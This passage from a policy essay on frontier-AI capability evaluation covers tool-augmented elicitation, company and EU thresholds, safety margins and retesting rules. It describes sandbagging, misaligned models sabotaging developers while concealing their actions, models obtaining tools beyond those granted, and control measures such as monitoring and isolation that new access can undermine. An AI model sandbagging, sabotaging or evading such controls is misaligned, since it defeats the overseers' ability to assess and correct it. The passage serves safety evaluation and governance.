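| 9 months | 2.5 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 months | 2.3 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |

Even these figures leave out better training methods, which let developers get the same performance from less compute. If such methods halved the compute needed each year, a g of 4 would have the same effect as a g of 8, and the lead time for a gain of 5 would fall to about nine months.

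The formula also treats a narrow improvement as general. A small model with a calculator might match next year's models at arithmetic but be no better than before at writing software, so the 1.2 years would apply only to arithmetic.

A gain measured on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Writing out reasoning step by step tends to help large models more, while a calculator presumably does little for a model that rarely makes arithmetic mistakes. Davidson and colleagues therefore measured each gain at a single scale and avoided extending it to larger models.

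A forecaster also cannot safely add up the lead times of several tools. Two tools with gains of 5 each would give a combined gain of 25, and a lead of 2.3 years, only if neither reduced the benefit of the other. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the real combined gain would be much lower, but had too little data to check. Any error in the estimated gain carries over into the lead time. For example, their implausible figure of 1.2 million for one mathematics benchmark would put the enhanced model about ten years ahead.

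The lead time is most useful as a rough guess on a test where larger plain models are known to improve steadily. If no plain model can do a task, neither the gain nor the lead time is meaningful.

### Forecasting better tools for an old model

For a model whose weights are public or stolen, the forecaster needs to assume that the model stays the same while the tools improve. This means predicting S*(m, C) for one model m as C grows each year.

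In 2024 SaferAI, an AI risk assessment group, proposed forecasting this growth. It extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how quickly the gains from post-training enhancements were rising, but it called its estimates very rough and mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It proposed experiments on how well different enhancements combine. It also wanted direct tests on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on compute-equivalent gains averaged over many tasks.

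Two later studies covered parts of this, but neither gives the yearly rate that SaferAI wanted. Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores directly, including scores on hacking tasks, but their strong forecast let the models and the scaffolds change together. AISI measured how a set of improvements affected one model's performance in cybersecurity, but it compared two agents at a single point in time.

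To measure how fast new tools improve old models, researchers would have to keep a few old models available and test them every year with the best public tools. Epoch and METR each came close to doing this once, when they changed their test setups. Epoch's scores rose significantly when it changed the scaffold, environments and token limits together. When METR moved to newer software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, though METR had not designed the move to get more out of old models. Until someone runs yearly tests for several years, a forecast for an old model has to allow for anything from almost no improvement to a large one.

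## Which tools should decide whether a safety threshold has been crossed?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold, even though learning how fast new tools improve old models would take several years. The answer can depend on the tools used in the test. A model might fail to break into a protected network with the product's own tools but succeed with tools that a criminal group could add.

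For misuse, the main published rules mostly favour the stronger setup. Developers first estimate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model without its safeguards, to decide whether the model needs protection. They then attack the protected product to test whether the protection works. The rules differ in how strong an attacker they assume and how hard testers must work to match that attacker.

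### Attackers and customers in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most explicit rule. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

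Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, for instance by adapting its tools, scaffold and computing time, or by training it further. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario, and "match the expected use context" of the model, including its scaffold and tools.

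To match the misuse actors, a test needs something like the maximal configuration. The expected use context is broader than the as-deployed configuration because it includes integrations that the company is planning or considering. It also includes integrations that customers already use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. For example, if a company knows that a rival's customers have connected the rival's model to laboratory robots, and can't rule out that its own customers will do the same, it has to test with equivalent tools even if it sells no such product.

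Testing only the attacker's setup can miss risks in the customer's. An attacker can buy the product and add tools to it, but some customers have tools that an attacker couldn't easily get. An electricity company might connect a model to its control software, and one mistaken command could then cause a blackout. A test that imitated a criminal gang would probably leave that software out. The European Commission lists access to critical infrastructure among the possible sources of severe risk, so testers have to search both the attacker's and the customer's possible setups for the more dangerous result.

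The code lets each company write its own risk scenarios, so a company that imagines only amateur attackers can satisfy the misuse requirement with a weak test setup. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the code does describe one group of attackers in detail. The group has the skill of about ten experienced professionals, several months, a budget of up to €1 million and its own infrastructure for cyberattacks. Companies don't have to assume the same group in their hacking tests, but their results would be easier to compare if they all did.

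The use-context requirement depends on what the company knows, so a company that pays little attention to its rivals' customers has to test fewer setups. Signatories must monitor their own models after release, and the chapter suggests watching software repositories and public forums. This monitoring should reveal many integrations, although the companies choose most of the methods themselves.

### How three companies describe the attacker

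OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the strongest plausible setup. The tests are meant to approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model "could extract" from the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They also adjust the setup to the access they expect an attacker to have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should fine-tune the model, because an attacker could.

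Some of OpenAI's thresholds mention tools directly. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, a model connected to tools and equipment can reach that level by completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat. A test without tools can't show that a model falls short of either threshold.

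OpenAI also discounts what attackers could do anyway. To reach the lower "High" level in biology, a model must help novices meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. The fixed date keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools available a year earlier, the comparison would soon include its own previous models. Five models in a row might then each add 4 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and each gain would look minor even though the total was 20 points.

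Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a slightly different standard. Google tries to give the model suitable scaffolding, computing time and other additions to assess the systems that "will likely be produced" with it, given the threats Google has identified. This standard arguably excludes a setup that only one attacker in a thousand would build, even if an adversary could extract a result with it. Google partly makes up for this elsewhere by acknowledging that other people may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors, and that its evaluations therefore have to be conservative.

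Anthropic's standard has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Researchers had to test models without safety training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights. The researchers also needed enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers".

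If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the claim that the model lacked the capability, which is appropriate because no finite set of tests can prove that claim. The company accepted that it might have to protect models for a substantial period without any sign that they were close to the threshold.

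Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains neither the "surprising advances" test nor any other specific standard for elicitation. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish a report on its reasoning every three to six months.

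Some of the new thresholds still describe an attacker. One concerns a well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, but it doesn't specify how hard Anthropic's evaluators must work to match that team. Anthropic says its separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, contains a tiered system for evaluating capabilities, so the company may still have more detailed standards than the main policy suggests.

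The 2026 rewrite makes the policy more flexible but harder to enforce from outside. Under the 2025 text, a critic could call it a broken commitment if the evaluators hadn't tried the tools of a moderately resourced group, whereas now the critic has to argue that the whole case for safety is unconvincing. But a fixed standard can become outdated. Anthropic's original policy set the effort for elicitation at 1% of compute, and in 2024 the company replaced that figure with a standard of matching the efforts of likely adversaries.

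### When a small chance justifies safeguards

The case for testing the strongest plausible setup is that underestimating an attacker is worse than overestimating one. Many people may die if testers underestimate an attacker, whereas overestimating one makes the company and its customers pay for safeguards they didn't need.

Let p be the chance that an actor reaches the dangerous configuration and uses it, H the resulting harm, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. Without safeguards the expected loss is pH, so they are worth their cost when

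pH > C, or equivalently p > C / H

With H = 100 and C = 2, safeguards are worth their cost whenever p is above 2%. At p = 5%, for example, the company spends 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

An as-deployed test provides little evidence about p. It may show that people who use only the product's own tools can't cause the harm, but p mostly depends on the few people who will use other tools.

Safeguards can also be worthwhile when evaluators have searched and found nothing. Suppose they still see a 5% chance that a dangerous configuration exists, and think an attacker would have a 50% chance of finding and using it if it does. Then

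p = 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

and the safeguards still pay. If a longer search lowers the 5% to 2%, p falls to 1% and they no longer do. Good elicitation can therefore save a company money as well as reveal dangers, because it gives the company better grounds for leaving a weak model unprotected.

For the harms in these policies, safeguards may be worth their cost even if the chance of harm is tiny. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the harm came to $200 billion and the safeguards cost $100 million, the safeguards would be worth their cost at any chance above 1 in 2,000. No existing evaluation can distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000, so this calculation can't settle a case near that line. But it does show that a search for dangerous capabilities has to be very thorough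 before finding nothing is reassuring.

The break-even point also depends on the response. In this invented example, H is again 100 and each response would prevent the harm completely:

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring of accounts | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Filters that also block some legitimate requests | 2 | 2% |
| Halting development | 30 | 30% |

It makes sense to have several thresholds with different consequences. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High level, and at the Critical level it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels, at which it applies its process in proportion to the risk. A dangerous but unlikely configuration can then justify closer monitoring without stopping a project.

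### What the maximal test leaves out

By the same formula, safeguards can cost more than the expected harm they prevent. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with a 0.5% chance of enabling a harm of 100, and spends 2 on protecting each one. It spends 40 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If testers are allowed to keep adding unusual tools until something goes wrong, they will eventually find a dangerous setup for almost any capable model, and the threshold will no longer separate the models that need protection from those that don't.

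A false alarm mostly harms legitimate users, such as a biologist whose questions the filter blocks. In cybersecurity, it can also lead to attacks that defenders would otherwise have prevented. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If a company withholds such a model after a false alarm, some of those flaws will stay unfixed, and C should include that loss.

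H should include only the harm that the model adds. If attackers can already get the same help from another model, protecting this one prevents very little harm. For this reason, Google takes into account the abilities and safeguards of other public models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Without a requirement like this to remain more protective, two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken their own.

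The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that the harm an output does depends largely on context that the model often lacks. The same persuasive email might be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, and the model writing it can't distinguish the two cases. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, for example in email systems that detect fraud.

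If they are right, a maximal test can show that a model writes highly persuasive emails but not that the model is unsafe. The same emails would do much less damage where filters catch them. In the formula, both p and H depend on the model's surroundings, so a capability score alone can't determine either.

This is a good argument against judging safety by a maximal score alone, but the score is still useful. People who build email filters need to know how convincing the emails could become, and a test with only the product's tools might underestimate that. The argument also applies better to fraud, which has many outside defences, than to a novel biological weapon, where expertise may be the main obstacle and, according to OpenAI's framework, society has few safeguards available.

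Another objection is that a maximal test doesn't account for safeguards that work. If a company blocks nearly every request for help with weapons and quickly closes the accounts involved, the unprotected model's ability is a poor measure of the danger to the public, as long as nobody steals the weights. A rule that banned every model above the threshold would treat this company like one with no safeguards, and would give neither company a reason to build better safeguards.

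The company frameworks generally avoid this problem by assessing safeguards separately. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report and, for models that need safeguards, a Safeguards Report. Google estimates "inherent" risk without safeguards and then "residual" risk with them.

Withholding a tool from a model should be assessed as a safeguard. Under OpenAI's framework, a company can argue that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, is safe because the system's design denies it the channels and permissions it would need to cause harm. That argument depends on the system around the model, which someone can change. A developer that counted a missing tool as a lack of ability would be mixing its assessment of capabilities with its assessment of safeguards, and would overlook how much its conclusion depends on withholding the tool.

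### Reporting the risk with and without safeguards

Measure 7.3 of the EU code requires each signatory to give the European Commission's AI Office a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". The fully elicited model presumably has no safeguards, although the Commission doesn't say so outright.

Two invented models show why a reader needs both figures:

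| Model | Chance of harm without safeguards | Chance of harm with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 1% |

Today the two products are equally risky. But if someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way around the filters, the risk from B rises twentyfold while the risk from A stays the same. A report needs both the 1% and the 20% to show that B's safeguards work and how much B depends on them.

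The two figures also correct the earlier formula, which assumed perfect protection. If safeguards reduce the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁, they are worth their cost when

(p₀ − p₁)H > C

For model B, with H = 100 and C = 2, the filters prevent an expected loss of 19 at a cost of 2. If they lowered the chance of harm only from 20% to 19%, they would prevent an expected loss of 1 and wouldn't be worth their cost of 2. Releasing B without filters would still be unsafe, because the company would face an expected loss of about 20. It would need better safeguards or would have to withhold the model.

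Testers can't get the figure with safeguards by using the product normally, because attackers will try to defeat its protections. Appendix 3.3 of the code therefore requires tests under adversarial pressure, such as attempts to trick the model or retrain it. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required its stronger safeguards to make it highly unlikely that people with a realistic attacker's access and resources could consistently get seriously dangerous help from the public product.

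Anthropic warned that such a test might be difficult or impossible to pass once the weights were public, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. Safeguards therefore often do little to reduce the risk from a model with public weights, so the result from the strongest plausible setup matters much more than it does for a monitored service.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic analyses the "remaining absolute risk", which it defines as the risk left after its safeguards. The reports must also include capability test results, so a reader may be able to work out roughly how dangerous the model is without those safeguards. However, unlike the EU code, the policy doesn't require a separate estimate of that danger.

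The comparison in the EU code can be imprecise because companies may express risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. If a company rated model B "high" without safeguards and "moderate" with them, readers would learn that the safeguards reduced the risk, but not whether they cut it by half or by 95%.

The AI Office gets some material for checking the estimates, because the report must describe how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. From these samples, an official might notice that an agent kept failing because of a broken browser tool, which would make its low score poor evidence of its ability. The public will usually see much less, because companies publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and they may remove details that would weaken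 their safeguards or reveal trade secrets.

### When the developer provides the dangerous tools

Some thresholds concern AI that greatly speeds up AI research, or a misaligned model that sabotages the company running it. These risks have little to do with outside attackers, so the tools the developer itself uses matter most.

Google says it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI-assisted research than it does, so it may judge whether a model has crossed its AI research threshold partly by how much the model speeds up Google's own work. If Google is right, the setup its researchers already use is close to the strongest plausible setup. The assumption would fail if a state with a larger research effort stole the model's weights.

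OpenAI and Anthropic also define their research thresholds largely by what a model could do for AI developers. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A test of the public product could miss that a model has crossed either threshold, because the companies' staff may have better tools and fewer restrictions than customers.

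For sabotage, the threshold depends on access. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and conceal what they do. The same model might meet this description when it works on Anthropic's training code but not when it fills in a customer's spreadsheet.

However, evaluators need to test a model with more than the tools its developer has granted, because it may be able to obtain others. An agent with a command line, for example, might find a password in a file and use it to get into another system. Evaluators therefore need to know what Sharkey and colleagues call the model's reachable capabilities, which include those that depend on tools it could get for itself. They can search for these by starting with the granted tools and adding whatever the model could use them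 to obtain.

A misaligned model could also conceal its abilities and score low even with the right tools. If there is evidence of this, OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes it. Failing that, the company should use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. Evaluators have to justify that bound with other evidence, such as the performance of similar models, because it doesn't come directly from the score.

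### How far practice follows the rules

Five of the twelve policies that METR compared did not cover elicitation: those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon did, though Anthropic's may no longer count because the rewritten version dropped its specific standard.

Having a rule hasn't always led to strong tests. An October 2024 review, included in Anthropic's history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that some of the company's evaluations had "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". Its examples were letting the model write out its reasoning and taking the best of several attempts, both of which an ordinary user could try. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps systematically.

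Outsiders can rarely check whether testers used the best scaffold available. OpenAI, for example, commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model, but the list doesn't specifically include the tools or scaffold.

Companies have sometimes dealt with the uncertainty by acting before a model clearly crossed a threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards. It says it is applying the same principle to the cyber abilities of its Astra models. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but ruling this out had become harder and took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, although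 its policy required a case of that kind only above the threshold.

Writing such a report is a much smaller burden than halting development, so comparing pH with C can make it worthwhile even when p is low. But a company that acts early still decides for itself what counts as close to the threshold, and it bases that judgement on the same uncertain tests.

A company might conclude that the risk of sabotage by its models is low mainly because the models couldn't yet carry it out unnoticed, and only partly because of its safeguards. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument. When the risk of sabotage first becomes plausible, the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and as the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions on the model's access. But a claim that models are unable to do something holds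 for the tools and permissions they had during the tests or could have obtained with them. A better scaffold or wider access inside the company could refute it. If the argument relied more on safeguards, such a change would be less likely to undermine the conclusion.

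## How do new tools undermine earlier test results, and what can be done about it?

A company can test a model thoroughly in March and correctly conclude that nobody could use it to do something dangerous, but that conclusion can be false by September even if the model hasn't changed. By then, someone may have released a better debugger, or a scaffold that keeps the model on track through longer tasks. Some test results stay valid much longer than others, depending on the kind of claim they support.

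### How claims expire

The coding product in the earlier example solved 45% of its tasks with a command line. This as-deployed result describes the product only until the company changes it. If the test took place in March and the company builds in a debugger in June, the 45% is still true of the March version, but new customers can no longer rely on it. The old score also becomes unreliable if the company removes a tool or shortens the time limit, though in that case it may be too high.

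A maximal inability claim can expire even if the company changes nothing. Let C_t be the set of configurations that the actor could assemble at time t. As long as the old tools remain available, new ones can only enlarge this set, so

S*(m, C_later) ≥ S*(m, C_now)

A model that was below a threshold in every configuration available in March may cross it in September with new tools, and the company might not find out.

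A demonstrated success stays valid longer than a failure. If the model solved 60% of the tasks with a particular debugger in March, no later tool can make that false. However, the tools used in the test may become unavailable. OpenAI closed its ChatGPT plugins in April 2024, so nobody can now repeat a result that depended on one of them.

New results can also show that an inability claim was false from the start. Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a kind of tool that had existed for decades, and overturned the published conclusion about the model's hacking ability. The original testers had missed a configuration that was already in C. They needed to search more thoroughly, whereas guarding against tools invented later requires a safety margin or a plan to retest.

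In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a new tool increases a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities, which already include what the system could do with any hypothetical tool. A true claim that a system lacks an absolute capability would therefore stay true whatever tools came later. But no test could establish such a claim, because the test would have to cover tools that nobody has invented.

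### What companies retested when they added tools

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help. The team's scaffold let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at the task in these preliminary tests, but the testers couldn't fine-tune it and had an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

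Nine days after the release, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, initially for a small group of users. They included a web browser, a Python interpreter and services from outside companies such as Zapier, which connected ChatGPT to more than 5,000 other apps. OpenAI and outside testers found that without safeguards, people could use the plugins to send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. OpenAI didn't report a new test of self-copying in the announcement.

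The earlier conclusion probably still held. The original scaffold could already run programs, so the plugins may not have added much, and agents remained unreliable for the rest of the year. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 agent that researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, but made several critical mistakes. Still, the test before release couldn't have shown that the conclusion would hold with thousands of extra apps.

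Anthropic did retest when it added a major tool. On 22 October 2024 it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't need stronger safeguards even with this feature, reasoning that using a computer mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had.

A month later, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Connecting 5 AI products to 10 services can take 50 pieces of software without a common standard, but only 15 with one, because each product and each service needs just one connector. The announcement was aimed at programmers and reported no new capability tests. Anthropic could have tested the first few connectors, but most of the tools that people would later connect didn't exist yet.

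The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used this protocol to connect Claude Code to their own tools. This shows that outsiders can build a dangerous configuration from parts that the developer never tested together. The October 2024 assessment may still have been right, since the attackers used a later model.

OpenAI tested the new configuration and changed its safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which it launched on 17 July 2025. The product combined web browsing and a command line with access to users' accounts in other services. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level.

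OpenAI had already written in its February report on an earlier research agent that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of giving novices this kind of help. The July launch also involved a newly trained model, so we can't tell how much of the change in classification came from the tools.

The most widely discussed reversal of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, resembles the Naptime case because the settings that tripled the score on the public games were available to every customer when ARC Prize ran its test. The factoring records of September 2026 are closer to a true expiry. In August, a tester could reasonably have said that a group with half a million dollars couldn't use an AI agent to factor a 260-digit RSA number. By the end of September, software existed that made this possible at that price. The claim was then no longer safe for any group with a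 copy, even one using a year-old agent.

### How much room to leave below the threshold

If better tools are likely to raise a model's score, a developer can require the model to be well below the threshold on the day of the test. Suppose a model scores 38 on a test of dangerous ability, the threshold is 50, and the developer expects better tools to add 2 points a month. The claim that the model is below the threshold should last for

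(50 − 38) / 2 = 6 months

or four months if the gain is 3 points a month. Errors in the original score matter just as much:

| Assumption | Points left | Gain per month | Claim lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is exact | 12 | 2 | 6 months |
| Tools improve faster | 12 | 3 | 4 months |
| The testers missed a setup worth 4 points | 8 | 2 | 4 months |
| The true score is at the top of the 95% interval, with 100 tasks | 2.5 | 2 | Just over a month |

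The developer also has to start the next test early enough to act on the results. If testing takes a month and strengthening the safeguards takes another, the developer has to start a new test four months into a claim that lasts six.

Steady growth is a convenient assumption, but a single tool can bring a large gain all at once. Suppose a tool worth more than 12 points appears at random about once every two years. The chance that at least one appears within six months is

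1 − e^(−6/24) ≈ 22%

so the claim has more than a one in five chance of failing early, even if ordinary progress is slower than expected.

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin below the level considered dangerous. A developer can add this buffer by lowering the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks. The low pass mark is sensible because a model that succeeds once in ten tries may succeed far more often with a better scaffold.

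They don't say how large the buffer should be, but they propose tracking how quickly the gains from enhancements grow and finding out whether the total gain has a ceiling. Without that information, a developer might choose a buffer that is too small, or one so large that it restricts many harmless models.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes a safety margin part of the formal argument for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting over a particular period, called the deployment window. If the argument is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to show that it will stay unable throughout the window, even as people modify it. The developer's testers probably won't find the best scaffold for a task, so the model has to be far enough from being able to cause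 one that better scaffolds are unlikely to close the gap.

They suggest measuring this distance with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can carry out each step of a cyberattack separately but not the whole attack has a smaller margin than one that fails at the first step. They think GPT-2, a model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But in general they find it hard to rule out that later modifications, such as better scaffolds, will make AI systems dangerous, so they want any argument from inability to rest on a large margin.

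This kind of argument gets harder to make as models improve, because a model that can do half of all office work probably has some of the dangerous abilities too. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on control measures, such as monitoring a model or isolating it from the internet. But the claim that nobody can evade these measures is also an inability claim, which new tools can undermine. If a company isolates a model from the internet and later gives it an email account, the model has a channel that the company originally assumed it lacked.

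Anthropic's experience shows that a margin is hard to measure. Under its first policy, from 2023, the warning was meant to come while a model was still about a factor of six short of the dangerous level in "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

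That reassurance is weaker for tools, which can improve in jumps. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, so a single tool could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer. The first policy also let effective compute grow fourfold between tests, which left a factor of only 6 / 4 = 1.5 for everything else. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because the surveyed gains were often narrow and Anthropic's tests already included some tools.

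Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no numerical buffer for tools. The company left "headroom" in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after a test, but warned that estimating such effects was very difficult. Its staff also had to forecast informally how much improved elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

The EU's code of practice also requires a margin without setting its size. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's chapter on severe risks, the margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around. A company could reasonably add separate allowances for the first two. In the example above, allowing 4 points for a missed setup and 12 for six months of better tools would put the highest acceptable score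 at 34, so the model that scored 38 would need safeguards immediately.

### When to test again

No margin lasts indefinitely, so developers also need rules for when to repeat a test. Some published rules require a retest after particular changes, and others after a certain amount of time.

Sharkey and colleagues make the broadest proposal, which is for auditors to review every decision that expands an AI system's affordances, including giving it a new tool, letting it learn from live data, loosening its restrictions or releasing it to more people. Developers would release a system in stages, perhaps first to trusted researchers and then to the public, with an audit before each stage. Even a change to the default instructions might warrant a new audit, because it could give the system knowledge it lacked.

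This rule prevents a company from avoiding an audit by deciding that a new tool is unimportant. It is also expensive, though Sharkey and colleagues deliberately gave cost less weight than safety. If a company adds one connector a week and each audit takes a team two weeks, auditing every connector would occupy two teams all year. Sharkey and colleagues partly address this by matching each audit's depth to the system's capabilities and affordances. A calendar tool for a weak model might need only an hour's check, while a strong model with a new link to a laboratory would need much more.

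The EU code has a similar trigger but leaves more to the company's judgement. Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's chapter requires companies to run lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses these points, which may depend on time, training compute, user access or affordances. For example, a company might rerun an automatic benchmark with a new tool connected. If the result is worrying, it has to look more closely or start a full risk assessment.

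Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. One listed example is a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances through "access to additional tools". If the company makes the change deliberately and intends to put it on the market, it must first complete a full risk assessment and update the report. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

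Suppose a company wants to let its chatbot control laboratory robots. If this would materially weaken its safety argument, the company has to finish the assessment before launch. If another firm builds the connection instead, the company has a "reasonable" time to update the report after learning about it. The code doesn't say how long that is.

Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the safety argument. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. A company that has added tools since its last report can't use the first exception.

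The code also makes it easier to tell when a company's argument for acceptable risk no longer holds, because Measure 7.2 requires the report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A company might write that its argument assumes nobody has connected the model to an automated laboratory. If someone later does, the company needs to update the report, and an official can cite the company's own statement.

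Anthropic's earlier rule for when to test was based mainly on elapsed time. Its first policy required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and found that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment of a new or existing model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. The officer in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

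A calendar rule can catch a tool that nobody reported to the company, because the testers look for the best available methods each time. But Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment within about a month of the trigger, so a powerful tool released the day after one assessment could go about seven months without a full examination. In the invented example with a gain of 3 points a month, the model would cross the threshold in month four, before the next assessment began.

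Anthropic dropped this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's regular risk reports cover every public model, so an old model gets a new analysis every three to six months. But the policy's section on timing doesn't require Anthropic to rerun the tests with the latest tools.

Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A similar rule applies to internal models, with a deadline of 30 days after Anthropic determines that one could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Both rules concern models, so Anthropic might not analyse a major new tool for an old model until its next regular report, though it could choose to do so sooner.

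Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the new reports catch such changes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy requires independent review if the public report is significantly redacted and the model is "highly capable", which the paper calls a very high bar. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request a review of other reports, but otherwise readers depend on the company's own account.

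OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers changes to an existing model more directly. It requires the company to reassess a model if the conditions of deployment change so significantly that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. OpenAI itself judges whether a change qualifies. Giving a chatbot a command line could easily qualify, but a slightly better search engine probably wouldn't.

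California's SB 53 leaves the question even more open. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't say whether a new tool counts as a substantial modification. Instead, large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. One company could therefore count a new tool that greatly increases what its model can do, while another counts only changes to the weights. Counting only changes to the weights fits the phrase "version of an existing frontier model" fairly naturally, but it would exempt some of the most important changes.

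In the EU, tools can also affect which rules apply. The European Commission says in its AI Act FAQ that a model's use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. Separately, if a "high-risk" AI system (a legal category that can include systems for border control or policing) is substantially modified, the provider may have to repeat the official check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

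The rules differ most when someone other than the developer builds the tool:

| Rule | Developer adds a tool to its product | Someone else releases a better tool |
|---|---|---|
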